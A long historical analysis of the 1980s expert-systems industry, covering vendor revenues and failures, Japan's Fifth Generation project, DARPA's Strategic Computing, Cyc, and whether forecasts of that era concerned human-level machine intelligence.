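The software firms were much smaller. IntelliCorp took in $22 million in 1989 and Teknowledge $14 million in 1988. Apex reached $8 or 9 million, Palladian about $3 million, and Lucid, which sold versions of Lisp for ordinary workstations, about $5 million. Their best recorded years add up to about $53 million, less than half of what Symbolics took in during 1986. Much of the vendors' revenue during the boom therefore came from computers, which a laboratory could buy without ever finishing an expert system.

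Senator's $1 billion figure is for investment, and it probably includes what companies spent on their own AI staff, which never appeared in any vendor's sales. Some accounts put the AI industry at billions of dollars by 1988. That is far more than the vendors' revenues, unless the total also includes internal spending or other products such as robots. The company figures best fit the judgement in Software Memories that the expert-systems business never grew very large and its vendors didn't prosper much.

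Forecasters expected far more. A 1986 projection put expert-system sales in 1990 at $800 million, which would have required growth of 61% a year from 1985. Forecasts of the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine Financial World, to $12 billion, from the consultants Arthur D. Little. If the figure of about $400 million is right, those two forecasts were 5 and 30 times too high. Someone could believe these sales forecasts without expecting HLMI at any date.

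Optimistic investors paid high prices for shares in expert-systems companies. Teknowledge sold shares to the public in March 1986 at 81 times its annual operating earnings. IntelliCorp had gone public in December 1983, and in 1986 its shares traded at about 50 times its expected earnings. Some customers bought expert systems because they feared being left behind. In a 1986 study for the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, most financial services executives were "less than enthusiastic" about expert systems, but a significant percentage thought it was too risky to stay out.

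### The collapse, cause by cause

LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987, having raised $40 million and made no profit since 1980. According to Graylin and colleagues, Symbolics's product sales fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Its revenue from training and consulting doubled over the same period to $25.5 million, but the increase offset less than a third of the fall in product sales. All of the Gang of Four lost money and cut staff during 1987 and 1988.

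**General-purpose workstations.** Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp five times as fast as an ordinary workstation at the same price. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months and the Lisp machine doesn't improve, the workstation catches up in about three and a half years. The maker of the Lisp machine can improve its design too, but it sells far fewer machines from which to recover the cost than a maker of general-purpose computers does. A processor that costs $20 million to design adds about $2,900 to the price of each of 7,000 machines, but only $100 to each of 200,000.

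Sun, Apollo and others sold workstations that ran the Unix operating system, and software firms sold Lisp for them. Knight thought a Symbolics machine was much better to program on than a Sun, but it cost about twice as much. By 1987, in Phillips's account, everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Withington's *The Lisp Machine*, written from inside Symbolics, links the machines' decline to standardisation and to advances in RISC processors, which use a small set of simple, fast instructions. It also mentions the failure of many vendors, which was partly a result of the other two causes. By the 1990s a DEC workstation could imitate a Symbolics machine in software about as fast as Symbolics's fastest chips ran.

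Bad management made things worse at Symbolics. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. Its chairman, Russell Noftsker, wanted to keep building specialised hardware. Brian Sear, whom the board had brought in to cut costs, wanted to sell the software separately and market more broadly, as Sun did. The board lost patience with the argument, and both men left in early 1988. The company had never agreed on its purpose. Its 1985 annual report described computers that made AI easier to use, but Noftsker later told Graylin and colleagues that "we were never an AI company". Knight doubted that better managers would have saved the company.

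Cheaper workstations explain why Lisp machines lost their market, but there was not much of a market for Lisp on other computers either. Lucid was well placed to gain if the demand for building expert systems had moved to those computers. It sold Lisp through Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other large manufacturers, and its technology worked. Yet its revenue never passed about $5 million, and the manufacturers lost interest when they saw that the market was not growing. Lucid presumably received only part of what they charged, so their Lisp sales were larger than its revenue. Gold Hill, which sold Lisp for personal computers, shrank from 85 employees to 10.

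Senator argues that shells failed as a business because the knowledge accounted for most of the cost of an expert system, and customers wanted programs that already contained it. Shell prices support his argument. By 1988, Paperback Software was selling a shell, VP-Expert, for $99. Cheap shells were less capable than KEE, but a $99 program could hardly have threatened products that cost hundreds of times as much if KEE had done most of a customer's work. Teknowledge, which was losing market share, responded with a lawsuit.

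The firms that sold finished programs did badly too. Palladian raised more than $20 million, never earned more than about $3 million a year, and closed in May 1989. Apex delivered a working product, but it lost most of its revenue when Congress changed the tax laws and its main client, Travelers Insurance, stopped creating tax shelters. Planners also disliked having to install special hardware, and some feared that the program would take their jobs. Both firms wrote in Lisp for Lisp machines, so it is hard to tell whether their customers rejected the programs or the computers.

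Lisp alone explains less of the vendors' trouble than people in the industry later thought. Phillips blames much of that trouble on the vendors' attachment to the language. Companies kept their data in databases and programs written in other languages, few of their programmers knew Lisp, and those who did were expensive. Yet Teknowledge, the first of the four to announce a switch to C, a mainstream language, did so at the end of 1985 and still lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million. IntelliCorp kept KEE in Lisp and made a profit of almost $1 million in 1989. It then moved its effort to another product, and customers were confused and stopped buying.

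Haigh, in his Communications of the ACM column, thinks the market failed mainly because most companies struggled to build the skills they needed. They had bought software to automate scarce expertise, but it required them to hire AI specialists, who were even scarcer and whose wages had risen because of the shortage. In 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. XCON's savings could justify a team of that size, but few other companies could afford one.

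Vendors noticed the same thing. Carl Wolf, who ran Gold Hill, told an interviewer that AI products were selling to people who were "very, very smart", a much smaller market than everyone else. John Price, formerly of Neuron Data, another shell company, thought that a successful AI product had to run on personal computers and be something an ordinary computer department could maintain. He thought most early firms had trouble with the first requirement and never came close to meeting the second. Neuron Data's experience supports his view. It wrote its shell in C, started on the Macintosh, moved to nearly every other common computer and signed up more than ten thousand licensees, but according to Price, its customers built impressive applications and put none of them into service.

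That last claim sounds exaggerated, but it points to the most important cause of the collapse. Even a company that could buy a good shell for a computer it already owned needed somebody to write the rules and keep changing them. Workstations also took the Lisp machine's market, and cheap shells forced prices down. Cuts in military research money made the fall steeper, because the Pentagon had been a large customer as well as a funder of research.

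### Why databases prospered

Haigh's Communications of the ACM column compares expert systems with relational databases, which reached the market at about the same time. A relational database stores information in tables and lets people ask for what they want without specifying how to find it. Both ideas began as bold proposals that many people thought impractical. Researchers built impressive prototypes, and startups with close ties to universities sold both technologies as general software for customers to fill with their own data or knowledge. Both also earned their inventors the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Relational databases became standard in nearly every large company and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses, but the market for expert systems collapsed.

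The comparison counts against the idea that university founders or academic habits caused the expert-systems firms to fail, because the database companies started out in much the same way. It also complicates the argument about empty shells, because relational databases were also sold empty and customers still bought them.

Filling a rule base takes different work from filling a database. A company already records its customers, orders and payments, and its clerks add to those records as part of their normal jobs. A specialist's judgement isn't on record, so a knowledge engineer has to extract it. New database records also rarely disrupt old ones. If a clerk adds a customer in Ohio, the balance of a customer in Texas doesn't change. But when the knowledge engineer in the heating example added a rule about gales, the program began to mishandle a case it had previously handled correctly. So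 a database can grow for years under the care of ordinary staff, while a rule base needs someone who understands how its rules interact.

Database skills also transfer more easily. Someone who learns to query one company's database can query another's, but a knowledge engineer who has spent a year learning how insurance underwriters think has to start again with aircraft mechanics. One pair of technologies cannot prove much, but the contrast fits Haigh's emphasis on skills better than an explanation based on hype or cheap hardware.

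### What became of the firms

Phillips followed the companies to 1999, and Senator takes the Gang of Four up to 2019.

| Firm | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Lisp Machines Inc. | Bankrupt in April 1987; the buyer of its assets soon failed as well |
| Xerox's Lisp business | Became a separate company in 1988; Xerox shut it down in 1989 |
| Texas Instruments | Discontinued the Explorer in early 1991 |
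| Symbolics | Bankrupt in January 1993; a successor company still supported its software in 1999 |
| Carnegie Group | Turned profitable in the early 1990s; went public in 1995; Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998 |
| Inference | Moved into software for call centres; went public in 1995; another company acquired it in 1999 |
| Teknowledge | Merged with a maker of manufacturing systems around the end of 1988; profitable again in 1994; ceased to operate between 2007 and 2010 |
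| IntelliCorp | Last profit of the period in 1989; turned to business-management software; sold its assets in 2019 |

The software firms outlasted the hardware firms by changing what they sold. Inference survived from 1988 to 1990 on consulting, the only part of the company that made money, and then found a call-centre product that customers could install and maintain easily. The Carnegie Group had never made a profit by 1989, but by 1992 it had recorded eight profitable quarters under a new chief executive who knew sales and marketing.

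LMI's best legacy was also software. In the summer of 1986, the group behind its process-control expert system left to form Gensym. LMI was gone within a year or so. Gensym went public in 1996 and had annual revenue of about $35 million by the end of the 1990s.

### Where the rules went

Senator's count of words in conference paper titles roughly measures how the label "expert system" faded. In 1989 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence set up a separate conference that accepted only applications already in use.

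| Year | Papers | "Expert" in the title | "Knowledge" in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

The word "expert" appeared in 29% of the titles in the first three years and 20% in the last three. The numbers are small and fluctuate, but the word remained in use for working applications. Over the same years it disappeared from titles at the association's main research conference, so researchers had dropped the term while people who ran such systems still found it useful.

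Titles are a crude measure, because only four of the 23 papers describing applications at the 1982 research conference, early in the boom, had "expert" in the title. A falling count also can't show whether companies had abandoned the technique or absorbed it into other software. The histories of particular products are better evidence, and several show that companies absorbed it.

NASA's Johnson Space Center was Inference's first customer. It used ART, Inference's shell, to build a system for controlling the space shuttle during ascent and descent, and wanted to install the system in mission control. But ART needed a Lisp machine, which mission control's strict equipment rules did not allow. NASA therefore wrote its own version, called CLIPS, and licensed it cheaply to industry. Phillips found CLIPS in widespread use in 1999, including in the products of Calico, a software company. ART derived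 from OPS5, the rule language of XCON, so companies were still using a descendant of XCON's technology after most of the firms that had tried to sell that technology were gone.

Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, so customers could attach rules to data already in the system without connecting a separate expert system. Companies such as Trilogy, founded by former students of Feigenbaum, sold rule-based programs that each handled one kind of business problem and came with much of the knowledge already built in. These companies still had to do a lot of consulting for each customer, but they planned and charged for it.

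Expert-system shells survived under a new name, "rules engines", which a bank or an insurer might use to hold its policies on credit or claims. Neuron Data made the change successfully and eventually became part of Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring company. By 1999 Neuron Data's website offered "business rules solutions" for websites and automated telephone systems, and the description did not mention artificial intelligence.

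## Government programmes and the Cyc project

Most companies that sold expert systems promised a better way of doing one job, but governments wanted much more. In the early 1980s Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community each paid for a large programme of computing research, and the Japanese and American planners put expert systems near the centre of theirs.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

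In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC) set up a committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo to study what computers the country would need in the 1990s. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced the resulting fifth-generation computer project at a Tokyo conference in October 1981. It would run alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*. The industry had classified earlier generations of computers by their parts: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips with very large numbers of transistors. The committee defined the fifth mainly by what its machines would be able to do.

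JIPDEC's (1982) summary of its findings starts with Japan's social problems. Productivity had risen in factories but hardly at all in farming, fishing, distribution and public services. Japan was short of land and energy, and its population was ageing fast. The committee thought that computers could help with all of these problems, and that information could become a resource comparable to food and energy.

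The technical aims went further. Users would speak to the machines in everyday language and show them pictures and documents. The machines' abilities to learn, associate and infer would be "just like ours", so they could make sense of vague requests. Their intelligence would "approach that of a human being". Read literally, that phrase is close to a general claim about machine intelligence, but the committee listed more modest applications, such as translation, question answering, computer-aided design and office automation. It also gave no firm date, saying only that it was natural to hope for a great leap in about ten years. P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards, a speaker at the conference, suggested that real computer vision, similar to an animal's, might have to wait for "the seventh generation or beyond".

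The engineers planned to use logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, much as MYCIN worked back from a goal. To make this fast, they would build computers with many processors that drew inferences in parallel. In the heating example, one processor could try *Plumber* while another tried *Gas company*.

Faster inference was probably the wrong thing to fund. MYCIN and XCON had done well with simple inference and good rules, and good rules were what people lacked. The committee planned large knowledge bases but did not explain in its summary how anyone would fill them. C. Read, who ran a research organisation for the British banks and advised Margaret Thatcher on information technology, warned the conference that people might end up with the technical tools and nothing to use them on unless work on organising the information started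 at once.

MITI's project began in 1982 at a new institute, ICOT, which built many prototype parallel inference computers, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment from 1982 to 1992 at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The dollar figure is based on a rate of about 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 rate of about 250 yen, the total would be about $217 million.

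The project failed by the standard of the committee's summary, because it did not produce a machine that could converse, translate and learn as the committee had described. The museum gives the technical goal as research and development on computer technology for "knowledge-based information processing", which ICOT could hardly have failed to carry out. The committee's standard seems fairer, because its aims were the ones that had caught the world's attention.

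### How the Japanese plan became an American argument

Edward Feigenbaum gave an invited lecture at the Tokyo conference, where, according to Garvey, he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. As soon as he returned to the United States, he began touring computer science departments at his own expense to warn about the project. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which brought this warning to the public.

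The book starts from the idea that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth. It argues that Japan, with few natural resources, had no choice but to dominate computing and build a "knowledge industry". If Japan succeeded, it would become the world's leading industrial power, and the United States would become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". The book concludes that Americans needed a large project of their own, for the sake of the economy and national defence.

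Garvey calls the threat empty, because the Japanese project was basic research and included no plans for commercial products. That is a good objection, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck did not invent Japan's ambition. JIPDEC's summary makes the same point as their book about Japan's lack of resources, urges the country to lead where it had once followed, and says the project would give Japan bargaining power. Their book lacked a good reason to think the machines would work. In April 1983 New York's *Daily News* reported that only two or three expert systems were in use anywhere. The article, reprinted in rbielak's *Blast from the past*, also estimated that the United States had only 50 to 100 knowledge engineers.

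The *Daily News* contrasted Feigenbaum with Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University who thought the Japanese goals unrealistic. Schwartz said that AI was possible "over the next couple of centuries". Both men agreed that American research was fragmented, and that the dominant supercomputers and thinking programs of the future would probably be Japanese unless Americans got organised. So even someone who thought HLMI was centuries away could support a national programme.

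In June 1983 Feigenbaum told a US House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable", according to *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019), a blog post. He later said that the book had won over congressional staff and "definitely helped sell" the American programme that followed. He had an interest in saying so, but the timing fits. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, also describes the Japanese plan as a shock to which Western research quickly adapted.

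### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished its plan, *Strategic Computing*, in October 1983. To explain why the armed forces needed machine intelligence, the plan describes a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. It was designed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same radar, began sending aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept tracking the middle of the group until it lost all four aircraft. Programmers then needed several days to write and test a correction at home and fly it out to the radars.

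DARPA's planners offered expert systems as a remedy because people could change a knowledge base quickly. But the radar failed because its designers had not thought of the tactic, and a radar run by rules would have failed for the same reason. McCarthy complained of this brittleness the following year. Changing a weapon's rules quickly is also risky, because a new rule can make the system get wrong what it previously got right. The planners wrote that methods for capturing practical knowledge, expert knowledge and common sense had "solidified", but this was not true of common sense.

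The plan centred on demonstrations that DARPA intended "to appeal to the military services", according to *Computer technology*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* of a history of the programme. The Army would have an autonomous vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of country on a reconnaissance mission, find its own route and identify targets. Air Force pilots would have an "associate" that took over routine chores, understood speech and exchanged what it learned with those in other aircraft. The Navy would have a battle-management system that suggested what the enemy intended, simulated possible responses, explained its reasoning and revised its own rules after each phase of the fighting.

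DARPA worked out what the vehicle would need by scaling up from laboratory experiments.

| Requirement | Typical in 1983 | Needed for the vehicle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the navigation system | 2,000 | 6,500 | about 3 times |
| Rules applied per second | 50 to 100 | 7,000 | 70 to 140 times |
| Instructions per second, for vision | 30 to 40 million (the fastest computers) | 10 to 100 billion | 250 to 3,300 times |

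All this computing equipment had to fit into 15 cubic feet, use less than a kilowatt, and work while the vehicle moved at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

DARPA could hope for faster chips, but people had to write the rules. The battle-management system needed about 20,000 of them, eight times as many as XCON had in 1983. The *Daily News* gave a working estimate of one hour for a knowledge engineer to get one rule from an interview. At that rate, 20,000 rules would take about ten person-years. At the rate XCON grew into a finished product, about 50 rules per person-year, they would take 400. XCON's rate is the better guide because it includes testing and revision, but even 400 person-years may be too low for naval warfare, where the enemy tries to create cases that the rules do not cover.

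DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. Its plan gave a detailed budget for $295 million of this, covering 1984 to 1986. Only $48 million (16%) of the detailed budget was for the military applications, and more than half was for underlying technology such as chips, computer designs and software. DARPA planned to increase spending on applications rapidly later, but in its early years the programme was mostly computing research. By the blog post's figure, DARPA spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

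According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column, speech recognition progressed well, but most of the other projects disappointed. DARPA dropped the autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, but the work it had funded on Navlab, a self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon, provided a foundation for later research.

The vehicle was a long way from its targets, but it was also dropped because the government was cutting budgets and the people who had designed the programme had moved on. According to the list of DARPA officials in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme (Roland and Shiman, 2002), Robert Cooper, the director who had shaped the plan, left in July 1985, and Robert Kahn, who had run the computing office, left that September. In November 1987 the office went to Jacob Schwartz, who had said that AI would take a couple of centuries. He regarded expert systems as clever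 programming and cut the AI budget sharply. The cancellation therefore reflects a sceptic's judgement as well as the vehicle's performance, although an enthusiast would probably have had to abandon the original specification too.

DARPA then moved its computing money to high-performance computing for "grand challenges", large scientific problems that need enormous amounts of arithmetic. Haigh quotes Roland and Shiman's judgement that the agency's leaders chose "to sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet". DARPA had commissioned Roland and Shiman's book but later withdrew the money, which suggests how awkward the subject had become. As Roland recalls, the official responsible reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Roland also found that veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals, methods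 and achievements.

The published goals of DARPA's plan were economy-wide, in a sense that includes war. Its planners thought the technology could "fundamentally change the nature of future conflicts" and expected commercial spin-offs on the scale of those from the transistor. Their mention of "human-like" capabilities for planning and reasoning sounds like a general claim, but they promised military products for particular jobs and described the vehicle's sight and movement as at least comparable to those of "lower animals". A careful reader of the plan would not have expected human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from it.

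### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American industry responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project with the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a for-profit consortium of 13 companies meant to protect the American computer industry. Garvey reports that the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* called MCC the "most direct business counter" to the Japanese project, while Haigh describes it as sponsored by the US government. MCC began to fall apart in 1994, after about a decade.

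Britain started the Alvey programme, worth about $500 million, which brought public money back to British AI a decade after the Lighthill report. The European Community started the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT), with $1.5 billion over five years. Garvey thinks the size of the American programme inspired ESPRIT.

According to Haigh, politicians were responding to a widespread belief that microcomputers were about to create an "information society", in which leadership in computing would matter far more to a nation's success than traditional manufacturing. That belief about the whole economy was reason enough to fund Alvey and ESPRIT, whatever ministers thought about machine intelligence.

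The responses cost far more than the Japanese project that provoked them. Even at Ishikawa's exchange rate, Japan spent about $42 million a year. DARPA spent about $100 million a year on Strategic Computing, and Europe planned to spend $300 million a year on ESPRIT. All these programmes covered more than AI, so the figures do not show how much each government valued AI, but they do show that the alarm was a poor guide to the size of the Japanese effort.

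After the Japanese economy collapsed in the early 1990s, American computer scientists described the Fifth Generation as a failure, and many claimed they had never believed in the threat. Garvey complains that nobody judged MCC, Strategic Computing, Alvey or ESPRIT as severely. He quotes an attendee at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "We've got the money." His complaint is fair, because a programme whose main goal is to keep up with a rival is hard to call a failure, particularly once the rival has stopped. ESPRIT and Alvey might still have done a good deal for European chips or software.

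### Cyc

MCC also paid for Cyc, the most general project to come out of the expert-systems boom. Doug Lenat, who had taught at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon and specialised in programs that made discoveries, began the project in 1983. He wanted to give a machine everyday knowledge rather than a specialist's, and he took the name from "encyclopedia".

Douglas Lenat planned to write an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge by hand into a semantic network, a structure that stores concepts and the links between them. He estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. As Haigh describes the plan, the system would then contain enough knowledge to learn everything else from books and newspapers, and might invent new heuristics.

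The plan depends on the idea that reading requires knowledge. In the sentence "They couldn't get the table through the door because it was too narrow," a reader knows that "it" means the door, because a narrow table would have fit. Grammar does not settle this, and a program that knows nothing about furniture can only guess. A program that knows enough to understand most sentences could learn new facts from them, which would help it understand harder ones. If this works, people have to write only the first part of the knowledge. The knowledge would also help with brittleness, since a medical program connected to Cyc might know that a patient can die from losing too much fluid, which MYCIN did not know.

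This was a claim about general intelligence, or very close to one. A machine that could learn whatever people have written down could take up most kinds of mental work, though it might not match people at running a meeting or raising a child. Lenat's plan resembles I. J. Good's idea of building a baby Newton and teaching it, except that Lenat meant to write down the child's knowledge first. The plan shows that researchers who moved from general methods to specialised knowledge did not always give up on general intelligence.

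Cyc's cost is unclear. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but these are probably totals for the whole consortium. Four hundred people would have finished 2,000 person-years of work in five years, but Cyc was still going when it left MCC in 1994. Over 11 years, $500 million comes to about $45 million a year, or $114,000 for each of the 400 people. If all of that had gone to Cyc, MCC would have had little left for microelectronics research. Cyc therefore probably received much less, and may never have had the labour that Lenat thought it needed. If so, its slow progress in the 1980s is weak evidence against the plan.

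Cyc's longer record counts more heavily against it. A private company took over the project in 1994 and, by Haigh's account, still develops and licenses Cyc, which has grown to 30 million rules. At XCON's pace of 50 rules per person-year, 30 million rules would take 600,000 person-years to write, so most of Cyc's rules must be far simpler than XCON's, or programs must have produced many of them. If Lenat's estimate of 2,000 person-years for the hand-written part was right, the system should have started learning from books long ago. Haigh writes that the grand vision did not materialise, partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to develop.

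Facts that are correct in their own contexts can contradict each other. For example, one person might enter the rule that dead people do not speak, and another might enter the plot of *Hamlet*, in which a dead king speaks to his son. The program needs a way to record that the king's speech happens only inside a play. Similar conflicts arise between law and custom, between old science and new, and between what people believe and what is true. Lenat expected new facts to become easier to add as the store grew, because the program would understand more. But a larger store also contains more facts that a new one can conflict with, as XCON's maintainers had found with a few thousand rules about computer parts.

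Senator still considers Cyc perhaps the most significant benefit of the expert-systems years, because it set out to record common sense in a formal representation that programs in many fields could use. That was a reasonable thing to build, but Lenat had meant the hand-written rules to be only the beginning.

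## What was claimed in the 1980s, and how much of it concerned general intelligence

Douglas Lenat hoped that Cyc would one day learn whatever people had written down, and the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project wanted machines nearly as intelligent as people. These ambitions are hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's thesis that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs. He wrote that the evidence was mixed and that he was "inclined toward" this reading, and he listed a closer study of the 1980s among the work he had not done. He based his reading on a historian's recollection, two articles in Fortune, a 1984 warning from AI researchers, and a collection of old forecasts.

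### What magazines and newspapers told their readers

Daniel Crevier, who published a history of AI in 1993, remembered reading about expert systems in the early 1980s. He had thought that broad artificial intelligence might still be many years away, but that programs that captured an expert's decisions on a narrow task suddenly seemed close. Muehlhauser draws the same distinction, and Crevier was following the subject at the time. But Crevier wrote this after the market had collapsed, when he could easily have forgotten hoping for more. He also describes older researchers cautioning younger ones against overclaiming during the boom, which suggests that some of the younger ones were doing it.

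In 1982 a Fortune journalist opened an article by ranking "genuine intelligence" in a computer with the Industrial Revolution, and asked whether AI researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. Muehlhauser guesses that this was only a hook, because the rest of the article is about how hard it was to get even simple, narrow programs to work. The journalist warned of the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that success with a simple system is a first step towards a practical intelligent machine. People who tried to go further had usually run into the combinatorial explosion. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune he worried that a fad would produce "romantic expectations" and then great disappointment, as had happened before.

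Muehlhauser is probably right about what the journalist believed. But journalists choose their openings to interest readers, so this one is some evidence that business readers found the idea of a thinking machine exciting, whether or not they expected to own one.

The same journalist returned to the subject in Fortune in 1984 and called expert systems "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering". Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, told him that the programs mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that had become practical as computing got cheaper. He judged expert systems no more intelligent than many ordinary programs and called two promises fantasies. One was a diagnostic program that would pool the knowledge of many medical specialists and do better than any doctor. The other was a system that would gather information from many sources, analyse it and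 give advice. The first promise was very ambitious but still narrow, since the program would only diagnose.

One sceptical journalist is a small sample of the press, though, and Muehlhauser quotes no enthusiastic coverage. In a more enthusiastic 1983 article, which rbielak reprints, the science editor of New York's *Daily News* wrote that Japan wanted supercomputers that could "see, listen, talk and think". Feigenbaum told the paper that AI would come to dominate computing, but the work he described was more modest. He looked forward to a program that would interview an expert through questions on a screen, and he thought that this alone would take many years.

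### The collection of dated forecasts

Muehlhauser's most striking evidence is a collection of 65 forecasts of when HLMI, or something like it, would arrive. Only three of them date from between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two, and the AI researcher David Waltz made the third. For all three, they extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match their estimates of the brain's.

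Moravec set out the argument in a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He thought intelligence must be easier to build than people assumed, because it had evolved separately in two major branches of the animal kingdom. He compared computers with nervous systems in two ways and found the computers short by a factor of about a million both times. He concluded that electronics could close this gap in ten years and that machines might equal people "perhaps by the next decade".

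A millionfold increase in computer power takes about twenty doublings. Fitting them into ten years requires a doubling every six months. At one doubling every 18 months, they take thirty years, which from 1978 means 2008. The wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 2010 as the forecast date in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, about two decades later than the date he had given a decade earlier.

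His argument has little to do with expert systems and in one respect conflicts with them. The builders of MYCIN and XCON had found that simple reasoning was enough and that knowledge was scarce. Anyone who accepted that had no reason to expect a faster computer to become intelligent, because speed does not supply rules. Waltz's *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines* appeared in 1988 in a special issue of *Daedalus* titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Judging by their titles, at least four other articles in that issue were about the brain or neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting connections between many simple units. Muehlhauser therefore seems right that these forecasts do not belong to the expert-systems boom.

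The collection also appears to contain no forecasts from 1980 to 1987, the boom years when companies were buying Lisp machines and governments were starting their programmes. Muehlhauser counts five forecasts by the field's founders before 1971, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes the same collection, counts six before 1980. The sixth is presumably Moravec's first. His second and Waltz's both date from 1988, the year after Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt.

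Either hardly anyone published forecasts in those years or the collectors missed them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect the forecasts, according to AI Impacts (2015), a group that studies such forecasts. Muehlhauser admits that the sample may be heavily biased. Eighteen of the forecasts come from a close group of futurists, including MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 come from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, most of which appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser thought that people who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different forecasts, and in his own reading he came across several that the collection lacks.

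His figures also contain an error. He sorts the 65 forecasts into groups of 5, 18, 23 and 29, which add up to 75. The last group, "other", should probably be 19, because he says the first three make up about 70% of the total, and their 46 forecasts are 71% of 65 but only 61% of 75. The error does not affect the three forecasts from 1971 to 1992.

The forecasts missing from those three matter more. In the *Daily News* article of April 1983, Jacob Schwartz, a sceptic, predicted that machines that could "dwarf human intelligence" were a couple of centuries away. Nilsson's *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) is stronger evidence against Muehlhauser's thesis. It reported that many AI scientists believed AI would inevitably equal and then surpass human mental abilities, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty". Nils Nilsson worked at SRI International, the laboratory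 that had built Shakey, and he published the article in *AI Magazine*, the field's own journal. A reader quoted the sentence back at him in *Letters to the Editor* a few months later.

Nilsson was reporting what his colleagues thought, so a collector of individual forecasts could reasonably leave him out, but his sentence is better evidence of the field's mood than one person's forecast. It puts HLMI between 2004 and 2034. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, 59% of respondents had expected HLMI within fifty years, so researchers' opinions may have changed less during the 1970s than the change in their funding proposals suggests. Muehlhauser thought that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss HLMI as a "medium-term possibility". He did not define the medium term, which would probably include twenty years but not fifty, so it is unclear whether Nilsson contradicts him.

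### The panel in Austin

Muehlhauser traces the term "AI winter" to a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, reproduce the discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired it. (John McDermott, the designer of XCON, was one of the speakers.)

Drew McDermott began with the "deep unease" of researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. In his worst case for 1989, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail to roll. The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and the Japanese government gets out of computing. Every startup fails, large companies lose interest, nobody can get money for AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said that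 "some" called this the AI winter, and that someone had asked him whether a nuclear winter was when the money for nuclear weapons ran out. The phrase "AI winter" was therefore already in use when he spoke.

He did not think the worst case very likely, "nor even a milder version of it", but a milder version did happen. DARPA dropped its vehicle at the end of 1987, several of the companies failed, and "expert" disappeared from the titles of papers at the association's main research conference. Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, was more accurate in expecting a shakeout fairly soon among the makers of AI computers and the expert-system companies. He also expected government funding to hold steady or grow, but three years later his agency cut its AI budget sharply.

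In Drew McDermott's worst case, a vehicle, a set of companies and two government programmes fail. He does not mention machines falling short of human intelligence. If researchers in 1984 had feared that the public expected human-level machine intelligence by 1990, this would have been the obvious place to say so.

Schank's worry was "not that expectations are too high, but that expectations are too low", meaning the field's expectations of itself. He said that researchers had forgotten that they were there to do science and were nowhere near a solution, and that students who came to a conference full of salesmen would think a doctorate meant building another expert system. He also described his new company, which sold educational software with no AI in it. When he had explained this to Oliver Selfridge, one of the field's pioneers, Selfridge asked whether it was "sort of like expert systems".

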